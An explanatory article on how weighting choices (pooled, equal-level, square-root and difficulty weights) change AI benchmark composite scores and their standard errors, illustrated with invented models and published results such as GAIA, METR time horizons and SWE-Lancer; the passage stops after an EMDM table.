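# Weighted and Unweighted Averages of Benchmark Levels, and How Aggregate Scores Can Overstate Performance

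## What a composite benchmark score is made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or stages of a game, that researchers give to different AI models under the same conditions to compare them and track progress over time. Many benchmark builders group the tasks by difficulty or subject and then publish a single overall score, which appears on leaderboards and in announcements of new models. To calculate that score, someone has to decide how much each group counts, and this decision can change the score by tens of points even if the model's answers stay the same.

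Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, treat a benchmark as a combination of datasets, metrics, and a way to combine the results. They argue that researchers in language processing have worked hard on the datasets and metrics but mostly combine the results by taking a simple average. A simple average is already a choice of weights, and there is more than one way to take it.

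### Terms and formula

Five terms are enough to describe how most such scores work:

- A task is one scored item, such as a question or a coding problem.
- A level is a group of tasks that share a difficulty grade or a category.
- The pass rate is the share of a level's tasks that a model solves.
- A weight is the share of the final number that a level (or a single task) controls. The weights of all levels add up to one.
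- The composite score is the final number, computed from the results on several levels.

Other writers use these words differently. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduces MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and calls each subject a "task". In the terms above, US history is a level of MMLU and each question in it is a task.

To compute the composite score, multiply each level's pass rate by its weight and add the products:

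S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + … = Σ wₖpₖ, where Σ wₖ = 1

Here pₖ is the pass rate on level k and wₖ is that level's weight, which is never negative. S therefore lies between the model's lowest and highest pass rates, and a suitable choice of weights can produce any value in that range.

If a benchmark gives partial credit, pₖ is the average score on the level instead of the pass rate, and the formula stays the same. A benchmark also needs a rule for runs that produce no result. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer screens, counts a missing result as zero and keeps the task in the denominator. Leaving such tasks out would raise the pass rate on every level where a run crashed, regardless of how the levels are weighted.

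Builders can also apply the formula at several levels. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on professional work, experts set weights for the checks within a task. The tasks in a domain count equally towards the domain's score, and the six domains count equally towards the total. The weights multiply across levels, so each of the 11 human resources tasks accounts for 1/6 × 1/11 of the total, or about 1.5%, and each of the 23 procurement and operations tasks accounts for about 0.7%.

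### One set of results, three scores

Take an invented benchmark with 60 easy tasks, 30 medium ones and 10 hard ones, and two invented models.

| Level | Tasks | Model A solves | A's pass rate | Model B solves | B's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 54 | 90% | 48 | 80% |
| Medium | 30 | 15 | 50% | 15 | 50% |
| Hard | 10 | 1 | 10% | 4 | 40% |

Model B solves fewer easy tasks than Model A but more hard ones, so which model ranks higher can depend on the weights. Model A alone is enough to show how the weights work.

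The most direct method ignores the levels and counts the tasks solved. A solves 54 + 15 + 1 = 70 of 100 tasks, so its score is 70. This is the pooled average. It weights all tasks equally, so the levels with the most tasks dominate the score.

The alternative is the equal-level average, which is the mean of the three pass rates: (90 + 50 + 10) / 3 = 50. It gives the 10 hard tasks together as much weight as the 60 easy ones.

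A third evaluator who wants hard tasks to count for more may weight the levels in the ratio 1:2:3. The weights are then 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and A's score is (1 × 90 + 2 × 50 + 3 × 10) / 6 = 36.7. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small games, similarly uses level numbers as weights.

| Rule | Weight of easy level | Weight of medium level | Weight of hard level | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70 |
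| Equal-level average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50 |
| Weights 1, 2 and 3 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 36.7 |

In the pooled average, a hard task counts as much as one easy task. In the equal-level average it counts as much as six, and with weights of 1, 2 and 3 it counts as much as eighteen. Solving one more hard task would have raised A's score by 1, 3.3 or 5 points, respectively.

A's scores range widely, from 70 to 36.7, because its pass rates differ so much between levels. When the weights change, the score changes by the sum of each level's change in weight times its pass rate. If A had solved half the tasks at every level, all three rules would have given 50.

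Real results are often closer to that flat case. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) rescored public MMLU results for 15 older language models with three sets of weights. One set treated the 57 subjects equally, another weighted them by their number of questions, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The best model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.69, 79.55 and 77.62, and the ranking of the 15 models did not change. Hait chose three similar sets of weights, so the results might be less stable under a larger change.

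### Two meanings of "unweighted"

Both 70 and 50 can be called an "unweighted average", because neither calculation uses explicit weights. Counting solved tasks gives 70 and treats all tasks equally, while averaging the three levels' pass rates gives 50 and treats all levels equally.

A line of algebra shows how they relate. Let nₖ be the number of tasks in level k, cₖ the number that the model solves, and N the number of tasks in the whole benchmark. Weight each level by its share of the tasks, nₖ/N:

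Σ (nₖ/N) × (cₖ/nₖ) = Σ cₖ / N

The level sizes cancel, leaving the total number of solved tasks divided by the total number of tasks. So an unweighted average of tasks is a count-weighted average of levels. For model A, the sum is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 10, which is 70 again. Likewise, the equal-level average is a weighted average of tasks, with a weight of 1/180 for each easy task and 1/30 for each hard task. The two averages are the same when all levels have the same number of tasks.

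Published work is inconsistent about which average it calls "unweighted", as two works on emotion recognition show. *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) goes through the derivation above and uses "unweighted" for the score in which every emotion class counts equally. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), a thesis in a neighbouring field, defines "unweighted accuracy" as total correct predictions divided by total samples. Model A's 70 would therefore be a weighted score in the first work and an unweighted one in the second. The thesis also gives a formula for "weighted accuracy" that weights each class by its number of samples. The class sizes cancel as they do above, so the thesis's two measures are equal, and neither treats the classes equally.

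MMLU has a milder form of the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues compute accuracy over all questions but label the table "average weighted accuracy". Both descriptions can be right, because accuracy over all questions equals the average of the subject accuracies weighted by the number of questions in each. However, a reader who takes the simple mean of the table's four discipline scores for the largest GPT-3 model will get 44.2, while the published average is 43.9.

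Text classification has older names for these averages, "micro" and "macro". The Stanford NLP textbook page defines macroaveraging as a simple average over classes and microaveraging as pooling all the individual decisions first. For pass rates, the micro-average is therefore the pooled average, and the macro-average is the equal-level average. The documentation for `sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support`, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes "macro" as the "unweighted mean" over labels and lists a separate "weighted" option, which weights each label by its number of true instances. For pass rates, weighting by size gives the same result as pooling because each level's weight cancels the division by its size. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, has a different denominator, so its weighted average can differ from the pooled score. The documentation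 warns that the weighted F-score can even fall outside the range between precision and recall.

Some papers use both conventions. *AutoGUIWorld* gives four interactive benchmarks equal weight in its overall figure, regardless of how many tasks each has, but pools all 1,581 examples in another benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well research agents find and organise scientific papers, reports recall as a micro-average and precision as a macro-average in the same table. Its appendix describes a check of six candidate definitions of recall against the published column, and only the micro-average matched. The best agent's recall is 20.92% as a micro-average and 22.14% as a macro-average. The agents rank in the same order either way, but anyone reproducing the table with the macro-average would get every recall figure wrong by at least half a percentage point.

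"Pooled average" and "equal-level average" avoid the difficulty, because each name includes the unit that counts equally.

### The question behind the weights

A's three scores are all correct. The difference between them is easiest to see by treating a composite score as the model's chance of passing a task drawn at random. A level's weight is the chance that the task comes from that level, and its pass rate is the model's chance of passing a task from that level.

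Each average equals A's chance of solving a randomly drawn task, but the method of drawing differs. For the pooled average, all 100 tasks are equally likely to be drawn, and A's chance is 70%. For the equal-level average, a level is picked at random and then a task within it, and A's chance is 50%. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the probability of drawing an easy task is 1/6, a medium task 1/3 and a hard task 1/2, and A's chance is 36.7%.

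Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, apply this reading to data from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a software task an AI can complete. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, some much larger than others. To judge how well statistical models predict an AI's success, they needed to weight the tasks, and they describe this as choosing which distribution of prediction problems to average over. Weighting tasks equally corresponds to drawing a task at random, while weighting families equally corresponds to drawing a family at random. METR compromises by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

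Deciding whether one set of weights is better than another requires a standard outside the benchmark. That standard is the target mix, the mix of tasks the score is meant to represent. Hait says it can come from logs of how people use a system, a population that some policy defines, or an explicit choice by the evaluator. He distinguishes it from the mix of tasks the tester happened to collect, which may be quite different.

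Suppose 80% of a support desk's requests are easy, 15% are medium and 5% are hard. With those weights, model A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 10 = 80. The desk should look at this score, provided that its requests at each level resemble the benchmark's tasks at that level.

The pooled average is therefore one choice of weights among others, not a neutral default. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing for online shops, gives every query equal weight, so each type of writing counts in proportion to its number of queries. That suits a shop whose needs come in about the same proportions. If a builder includes many easy tasks only because they are cheap to write, the pooled score reflects the builder's budget. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), on labelling grievances in online posts, says that a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture "estimates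 no well-defined quantity". The remedy it accepts is to reweight the sample to a stated target population.

A target mix can reflect how much each task is worth rather than how often it occurs. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes task weights this way, and cites a benchmark of office work that weights tasks by recorded human working time or by an estimate of their price. It says authors should state where such weights come from. The equal weights in *AlphaEval* also rest on a judgement, that an agent ready for production should be competent in every occupational domain. An average enforces this only loosely, since an agent that scores 90 in five domains and zero in the sixth still gets 75.

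The mix of tasks in a benchmark can differ greatly from the mix in real use. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with a coding agent. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, but well under half of the engineers' messages in sessions with three or more messages. Their other messages included planning, code review and questions about how existing code works. The shares of messages are approximate, because a language model sorted the messages into types and three such models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels. But labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

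New weights can correct the balance between features and bug fixes, but they cannot account for requests to explain code if the benchmark has no such tasks, because there is no pass rate to weight. Slinko and colleagues therefore generate new questions about the code and add them to the existing tasks. They also found visibly different mixes of tasks in three public collections of coding sessions, and conclude that no coding benchmark is realistic for everyone and that builders should state the intended use.

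## Weighting by the number of tasks

An evaluator with no target mix still has to choose weights, and often knows only the number of tasks in each level. The pooled average weights each level by its number of tasks, while the equal-level average ignores that number. For model A, the pooled average is 70 and the equal-level average is 50. A short derivation shows what causes this 20-point gap and when it disappears.

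### The gap between the two averages

Let K be the number of levels and sₖ = nₖ/N the share of the benchmark's tasks that belong to level k. The pooled average weights each level by sₖ and the equal-level average weights it by 1/K, so the difference is

pooled − equal-level = Σ (sₖ − 1/K) pₖ

The shares add up to one, so their mean is 1/K and the brackets add up to zero. Subtracting the model's mean pass rate p̄ from every pₖ therefore leaves the sum unchanged:

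Σ (sₖ − 1/K)(pₖ − p̄) = K × Cov(s, p)

The covariance is the mean, across levels, of the products on the left. It is positive when larger levels tend to have higher pass rates. This formula divides by K, but statistical software often divides by K − 1 by default.

| Level | A's share of tasks minus the mean share | A's pass rate minus its mean pass rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +26.7% | +40 points | +10.7 |
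| Medium | −3.3% | 0 points | 0 |
| Hard | −23.3% | −40 points | +9.3 |

The products add up to 20, so their mean, the covariance, is 6.67. Multiplying the covariance by three, the number of levels, gives 20 again. The hard level contributes almost as much to the gap as the easy one, because A does badly on it and pooling gives it little weight.

The gap depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Model B's pass rates fall less steeply than Model A's, and its gap is 10.3 points (67 against 56.7). A model with A's pass rates in reverse, 10% on easy tasks and 90% on hard ones, would score 30 when all tasks are pooled and 50 when levels are weighted equally, a gap of −20 points. The gap is also slightly negative for GPT-3 on MMLU, because GPT-3 did slightly worse, on balance, in the disciplines with more questions.

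A covariance is the product of a correlation and two standard deviations, so the gap can also be written as

pooled − equal-level = K × r × σₛ × σₚ

where σₛ measures how unequal the levels are in size, σₚ measures how much the model's pass rate varies between them, and r is the correlation between size and pass rate. The gap closes if any of the three is zero. A benchmark builder controls only σₛ, and can make it zero by giving every level the same number of tasks.

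### GAIA's published averages

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announces an agent that browses the web and writes reports. It includes results on GAIA, a public benchmark of real-world questions at three levels of difficulty. The last column below is the unweighted mean of the scores on the three levels.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Published average | Equal-level average |
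|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 | 63.64 | 59.22 |
| Deep research, single attempt | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.60 | 67.36 | 63.65 |
| Deep research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.66 | 73.21 | 58.03 | 72.57 | 69.97 |

The announcement labels the published column "Avg." and doesn't give the number of questions in each level, but the percentages are enough to infer sizes of 53, 86 and 26. The previous best system would then have answered 36, 58 and 11 questions correctly, or 105 of 165, which is 63.64%. The same sizes reproduce both deep research averages to two decimal places. The published figures are therefore pooled averages over all questions, and they differ from the unweighted means of the three levels by 2.6 to 4.4 points.

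These gaps are much smaller than model A's 20 points. In GAIA, the middle level is the largest, and level 1 has 32% of the questions, close to a third. For the single-attempt result, level 1 contributes −0.1 points to the gap, level 2 contributes 1.0 and level 3 contributes 2.8. Deep research's pass rates also vary less between levels than A's, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points compared with 32.7.

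The choice of average also affects how large an improvement looks. Going from a single attempt to a consensus of 64 raised the level 3 score by 10.4 points and the other two by about 4 each. Level 3 counts for 16% of the pooled average and a third of the equal-level average, so the pooled average rises by 5.2 points and the equal-level average by 6.3.

These scores are now out of date, since AI agents have advanced considerably since February 2025. OpenAI also found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, and it blocked several websites during its test. A score from an agent with unrestricted web access could therefore partly reflect answers that it looked up.

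### When the choice makes little difference

Other benchmarks give nearly the same ranking under both averages. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compares 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, such as finding promoters or splice sites. Each task is a classification problem, scored on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The rank correlation between the pooled and equal-level rankings was 0.988, which for 40 models means a typical move of just under two places.

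A comparison within the benchmark also gave the same result with both averages. Among the 36 models with suitable training data, Ledneva and colleagues counted 25 cases in which a model beat another at least five times its size.

The covariance formula helps explain this. If dₖ is the difference between two models' scores on level k, moving from weighting levels equally to pooling changes the difference between their overall scores by K × Cov(s, d). The difficulty of each level cancels out because it affects both models. The change depends only on whether one model's advantage is concentrated in the larger levels.

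In GENEB, much of the variation between categories is common to the models. Promoter and species-classification tasks are easier for all of them, while DNA methylation and virus tasks are hard. If pooling raises every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. The models also differ enough in overall quality, by 0.13 between some otherwise similar models, that a small uneven shift rarely changes their order.

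Model A, by contrast, leads model B by 10 points on easy tasks, ties on medium ones and trails by 30 on hard ones, so its only lead is on the level with the most tasks. Switching from weighting the levels equally to pooling all tasks turns A's 6.7-point deficit into a 3-point lead, a change of 9.7 points.

Agreement between two averages is weak evidence that either describes a model's performance on a particular kind of task. Ledneva and colleagues call aggregate leaderboards unstable because rankings vary sharply from one category to another. The model Enformer, for example, has a moderate overall rank but comes first in three of the 13 categories, including enhancers. A laboratory that studies enhancers would overlook Enformer if it chose a model by either average.

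The two GENEB rankings also use the same 100 tasks. Larger changes in weight can have larger effects, as Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They ranked about 55 models on every possible selection of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. Leaving out a task is the same as setting its weight to zero. Among the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first.

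### Weights between the two averages

An evaluator can also choose a compromise between pooling and equal levels. A simple family of weights raises each level's size to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

wₖ = nₖ^α / Σ nⱼ^α

Setting α = 1 gives the pooled average, and α = 0 gives the equal-level average. With α = 1/2, each level's weight is proportional to the square root of its number of tasks.

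| α | Weight of easy level | Weight of medium level | Weight of hard level | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70 | 67 |
| 1/2 | 47.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50 | 56.7 |

The weight of a single task is proportional to nₖ^(α−1), so at α = 1/2 it is inversely proportional to the square root of its level's size. A's score rises steadily with α because its pass rates rise with level size. The formula also allows values of α outside the range 0 to 1. At α = −1, the smallest level counts most, the weights are 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, and A scores 27.8.

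The square-root weights that METR gives to families of related tasks in its time-horizon work are the case α = 1/2. One family is looking up facts on Wikipedia, and another is converting data files from one format to another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rule "to reduce the influence of large task families". Without these weights, a model that can do an exercise would get credit for it 20 times if the suite had 20 versions of it.

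METR (2026) described the same square-root rule in a March note on its modelling assumptions, when its task families had between one and 20 tasks each. Under this rule, a family of 20 tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one. It would count 20 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and only as much if all families had equal weight.

The time horizon is not itself an average. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes a human:

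p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR fits h and β to the observed successes and failures, and each task's weight determines how much it counts in the fit. Kwa and colleagues also used the weights when averaging success rates, so their statement that recent models completed about half of all tasks refers to a square-root-weighted average.

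Grouping tasks into families involves judgement too. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, they treated all issues from the same code repository as one family. The same rule would have produced different weights with a different grouping.

The exponent has had a modest effect on METR's results. METR found that removing the family weights changed time horizons by less than 10%, and Kwa and colleagues had already reported that the growth trend barely depended on the weighting. The selection of tasks mattered far more for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR dropped the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models changed by only 5–10%. METR attributes the larger drop mainly to five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

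Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the choice of weights affects which statistical model best predicts AI success. They combined four measures of accuracy with three sets of weights: equal weights for tasks, equal weights for task families, and METR's square-root weights. Their baseline was a variant of METR's curve with the same steepness for every AI. Both of their proposed models beat the baseline on all 12 combinations, and the baseline beat METR's original curve on 11. The exception used equal task weights.

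METR's March description applies to Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR (2026) introduced in January when it expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a further update, published in November. The update adds tasks that take humans far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). New task families reduce the existing families' share of the total weight under any value of α, so results from different versions of the suite are not directly comparable.

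### The standard error of a weighted score

Weights also affect how precise a score is. A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its builders could have written, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary between such samples.

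If a level has nₖ independent tasks and the model passes a share pₖ of them, the variance of that pass rate is about pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ. Multiplying a pass rate by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight. The variances of independent levels add up, so the standard error of the composite score is

SE = √( Σ wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ )

For A, the variances of the three pass rates are 0.0015, 0.0083 and 0.0090. The hard level has the highest variance because it has only 10 tasks. A's pass rates of 90% on the easy level and 10% on the hard level are equally far from 50%, but the easy level has 60 tasks, so its variance is lower.

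| Rule | A's score | Standard error | Value of one hard task | Hard level's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 70 | 3.7 points | 1 point | 7% |
| Square-root weights | 61.2 | 4.0 points | 1.9 points | 21% |
| Equal-level average | 50 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points | 48% |
| Weights 1, 2 and 3 | 36.7 | 5.7 points | 5 points | 70% |

Each task is worth its level's weight divided by the number of tasks in that level. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, one lucky guess or faulty answer key on a hard task moves the score by almost as much as the standard error.

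A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. A's interval runs from about 63 to 77 with pooling, 41 to 59 with equal weights, and 26 to 48 with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A's three-point lead over B in the pooled average is smaller than the standard error of A's score alone.

Miller's basic formula for questions scored right or wrong is simpler. It gives a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/n), where S is the overall score and n is the total number of questions. For A's pooled score this comes to 4.6 points, against 3.7 in the table. The basic formula gives a larger figure because it allows for the chance that a new set of 100 tasks would contain more or fewer hard ones. The weighted formula treats the mix as fixed at 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard tasks, so it suits benchmarks with planned level sizes.

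For the single-attempt deep research result on GAIA, the weighted formula gives a standard error of about 3.6 points for the pooled average and 4.2 for the equal-level average. These are upper estimates if the published percentages average several runs, because partial scores on a task vary less than all-or-nothing ones.

Equal weights reduce precision largely because the levels have different numbers of tasks. If A had the same pass rates on a benchmark with 100 tasks split almost evenly between the levels, the standard error of its equal-level average would be 3.8 points instead of 4.6. A builder who plans to report an equal-level average can therefore make it more precise, without increasing the total number of tasks, by writing fewer easy tasks and more hard ones. Adding tasks to an existing benchmark helps most in the level that contributes most to the variance. Raising the number of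 hard tasks from 10 to 40, with A's pass rate unchanged, would cut the standard error under weights of 1, 2 and 3 from 5.7 to 3.9 points.

The formula is least reliable for small levels, where it matters most. It uses a normal approximation, which works poorly for one success in 10 tasks. An exact 95% interval for A's pass rate on hard tasks runs from 0.3% to 44.5%, which is far from symmetrical around 10%. If A had solved no hard tasks, the formula would put the error from that level at zero, which is wrong. A report should give an exact interval for small levels, or at least show the number of solved tasks next to the percentage.

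### Groups of related tasks

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, and many benchmarks violate this. A reading test may have several questions about one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For an average over n questions it is approximately

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations)² )

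where a deviation is a question's score minus the overall average. Adding up the deviations within each group before squaring means that successes and failures that occur together increase the error, while those that offset each other do not.

Suppose A's 30 medium tasks fall into six groups of five, and A solves every task in three groups and none in the other three. Its pass rate on medium tasks is still 50%, but that rate now comes from six independent results instead of 30. The standard error of the pooled average rises from 3.7 to 6.6 points, and that of the equal-level average from 4.6 to 7.6.

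Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H.

These ratios give a rough test of METR's square-root rule. If grouping multiplies the standard error by f, it multiplies the variance by f², so a group of m questions carries about as much information as m/f² independent ones. An evaluator who wanted the most precise estimate of overall performance would weight each group by m/f².

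| Benchmark | Average questions per group | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Independent questions a group is worth | Square root of group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 3.05 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 1.10 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Square-root weighting is close to the most precise choice for MGSM. On DROP it gives large groups too much weight, and nearly equal weight per passage would be more precise. On RACE-H it gives them too little, and pooling would be more precise. The figures are approximate because passages differ in their number of questions, but no single exponent seems to suit every benchmark. The square root is a reasonable default when nobody has measured how strongly the tasks in a group are related.

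A precise estimate is also of little use if it is for the wrong mix of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian call the square-root weighting a heuristic. They avoid it in one of their statistical models by including a separate difficulty effect for each task family, which directly accounts for the similarity between related tasks.

METR handles grouping with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates new test suites by resampling the existing one. It draws families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. METR recalculates the weights and the time horizon for each simulated suite, and the spread of the results gives the confidence interval. In March 2026 the intervals often extended by a factor of two in both directions, while dropping the weights changed the time horizon by under 10%.

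Repeated attempts at the same task are also a form of grouping. METR typically runs each AI model eight times on a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each question first and then calculating the standard error across questions.

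*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, computes clustered standard errors from a table with one row per item. The accompanying paper cites Miller's threefold increase as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller's figure comes from DROP, where each group consists of different questions about the same passage.

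## Weighting by difficulty

The equal-level average makes each hard task count for more than an easy one only because the invented benchmark has fewer hard tasks. Difficulty weights do this deliberately, which requires a difficulty rating for every task. Benchmark builders can take ratings from their own judgement, the time people need, the price of the work, or the failure rates of other models. If all tasks in level k have the rating dₖ, and each task's weight is proportional to its rating, the weight of the level is

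wₖ = nₖdₖ / Σ nⱼdⱼ

The table applies this formula to models A and B with invented ratings.

| Source of the rating | Ratings of easy, medium and hard tasks | Weights of the three levels | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' tiers | 1, 2, 3 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 58 | 60 |
| Human solving time | 5, 30, 240 minutes | 8.3%, 25%, 66.7% | 26.7 | 45.8 |
| Price of the work | $100, $300, $1,500 | 20%, 30%, 50% | 38 | 51 |
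| Failure rate of older models | 10%, 50%, 90% | 20%, 50%, 30% | 46 | 53 |
| Failure rate of newer models | 1%, 8%, 30% | 10%, 40%, 50% | 34 | 48 |

A's score ranges from 26.7 to 58 for the same answers. A solved more tasks, but B leads in every row because all five sets of ratings shift weight away from the easy level, the only level where A does better.

### Tiers, time and price

Benchmark builders assign difficulty tiers by judgement or by a rule they followed when writing the tasks. The tier number can serve as the weight, but it only ranks the tasks. A tier-3 task is harder than a tier-1 task, but not necessarily three times as hard. Weights of 1, 2 and 10 would keep the same order but lower A's score from 58 to 42.7. A scored 36.7 when the weights 1, 2 and 3 were applied to whole levels instead of single tasks.

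A tier can also measure something other than difficulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes RM-Bench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two answers. Its easy tier pairs a detailed, formatted correct answer with a terse wrong one, and its hard tier reverses the styles. The tier depends on how strongly the presentation favours the wrong answer, while the underlying question stays the same.

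Human solving time has a natural unit, and ratios between times are meaningful, but time reflects length as well as difficulty. Copying figures from 500 receipts takes hours but little skill, while an expert who sees the trick may finish a hard proof in minutes. The times also depend on who does the tasks. People who give up leave no completion time, so the data are thinnest for the hardest tasks. In the table, each hard task counts as much as 48 easy ones, and the 10 hard tasks carry two-thirds of the total weight.

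A task's price measures what someone will pay for the result. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of over 1,400 software tasks from the freelance site Upwork, worth more than $1 million in total. Models write code in some tasks, which pay up to $32,000, and act as managers in others, choosing the best technical proposal.

SWE-Lancer reports both the share of tasks solved and the dollars earned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones, and earned an estimated $403,000, or about 40% of the total. Dollars earned divided by dollars available is a pass rate weighted by price. A $32,000 task makes up about 3% of the weight, around 45 times as much as it would if all tasks counted equally. The price-weighted rate lies between the coding and managerial pass rates, but so would an unweighted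 rate over all tasks, so these numbers don't show whether the model did better on cheap or expensive tasks. The results are from early 2025, and current agents are much more capable.

Prices depend on difficulty, but also on urgency, the client's budget and local wages. They also change with the market. If AI agents make one kind of work cheap, new tasks of that kind will carry less weight, even if they are no easier for a person.

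### Weights from other models' failures

Failure rates are easy to obtain, since the results often already exist, and they measure difficulty for AI models rather than for people. But the weights depend on the pool of reference models. In the last two rows of the table, the tasks and A's answers are the same, yet A's score drops from 46 to 34 because the models in the newer pool fail far fewer easy and medium tasks. Scores from different years are comparable only if the evaluator keeps the same pool, but an old pool gradually stops reflecting which tasks are hard for current models.

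Failure-based weights are also circular if the pool includes the models being ranked. In the extreme case, A is the whole pool and each task's weight is proportional to A's failure rate on it. Only the 30 tasks that A failed then count, so A scores zero. B solved at least three of those tasks, so it scores at least 10. If B is the whole pool instead, B scores zero and A scores at least 18. A large pool reduces the effect, but closely related models tend to fail the same tasks, so those tasks still gain weight.

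Reweighted leaderboards go back largely to two papers. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, estimated the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models together, using the item response theory described below. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, set difficulty weights directly. They tested 10 language models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and measured difficulty in three ways: how often simple classifiers got a review right, how much it resembled the training data, and how confident the model was in its answer. Eight models changed rank under the first measure, nine under the second and six under the third.

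Scores also fell, by as much as 63% with one version of the first measure, and Mishra and Arunkumar interpret the fall as a correction of inflated results. But their metric also deducts marks for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns a task's full weight and a wrong answer loses it, the result is 2S − 1, where S is the ordinary weighted score as a fraction. Even without difficulty weights, this penalty would lower A's pooled score from 70 to 40. The penalty therefore explains part of the fall in scores, but not the changes in rank, because 2S − 1 keeps the models in the same order.

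Mishra and Arunkumar also found that although RoBERTa-Large, a transformer, had higher overall accuracy than a simpler network, it made more mistakes on the reviews that were easiest for simple classifiers. A difficulty rating based on one kind of model may therefore not apply to another.

Difficulty weights can still make a benchmark more useful. *ILDAE* (2022) compared how well weighted and ordinary accuracy predicted performance on data from other sources. Weighted accuracy had a 5.2% higher rank correlation with that performance. The gain is small, but it was measured against a standard outside the benchmark.

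### EMDM

On many older benchmarks, the best models all score close to 100%. *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks* (Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Enhanced Model Differentiation Metric (EMDM), which uses weights chosen to spread these scores out again.

A baseline model, Mistral 7B, answers every question twice. The unguided prompt contains only ordinary worked examples, while the guided prompt includes the question itself and its correct answer. GPT-4 then judges the reasoning in each response. A response can have a right or wrong answer and right or wrong reasoning, which gives four outcomes per prompt and 16 combinations across the two prompts. An optimiser assigns each combination a weight between 0.1 and 2.0, with higher weights where the other models' scores differ most.

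In ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most questions received a weight of 0.1, while 159 received the maximum of 2.0. Mistral 7B got these 159 wrong with faulty reasoning when it had no guidance, and its reasoning was still faulty when it was given the answer. They make up 14% of the questions but carry 72% of the total weight.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | EMDM score |
|---|---|---|
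| Mistral 7B | 79 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 55 |
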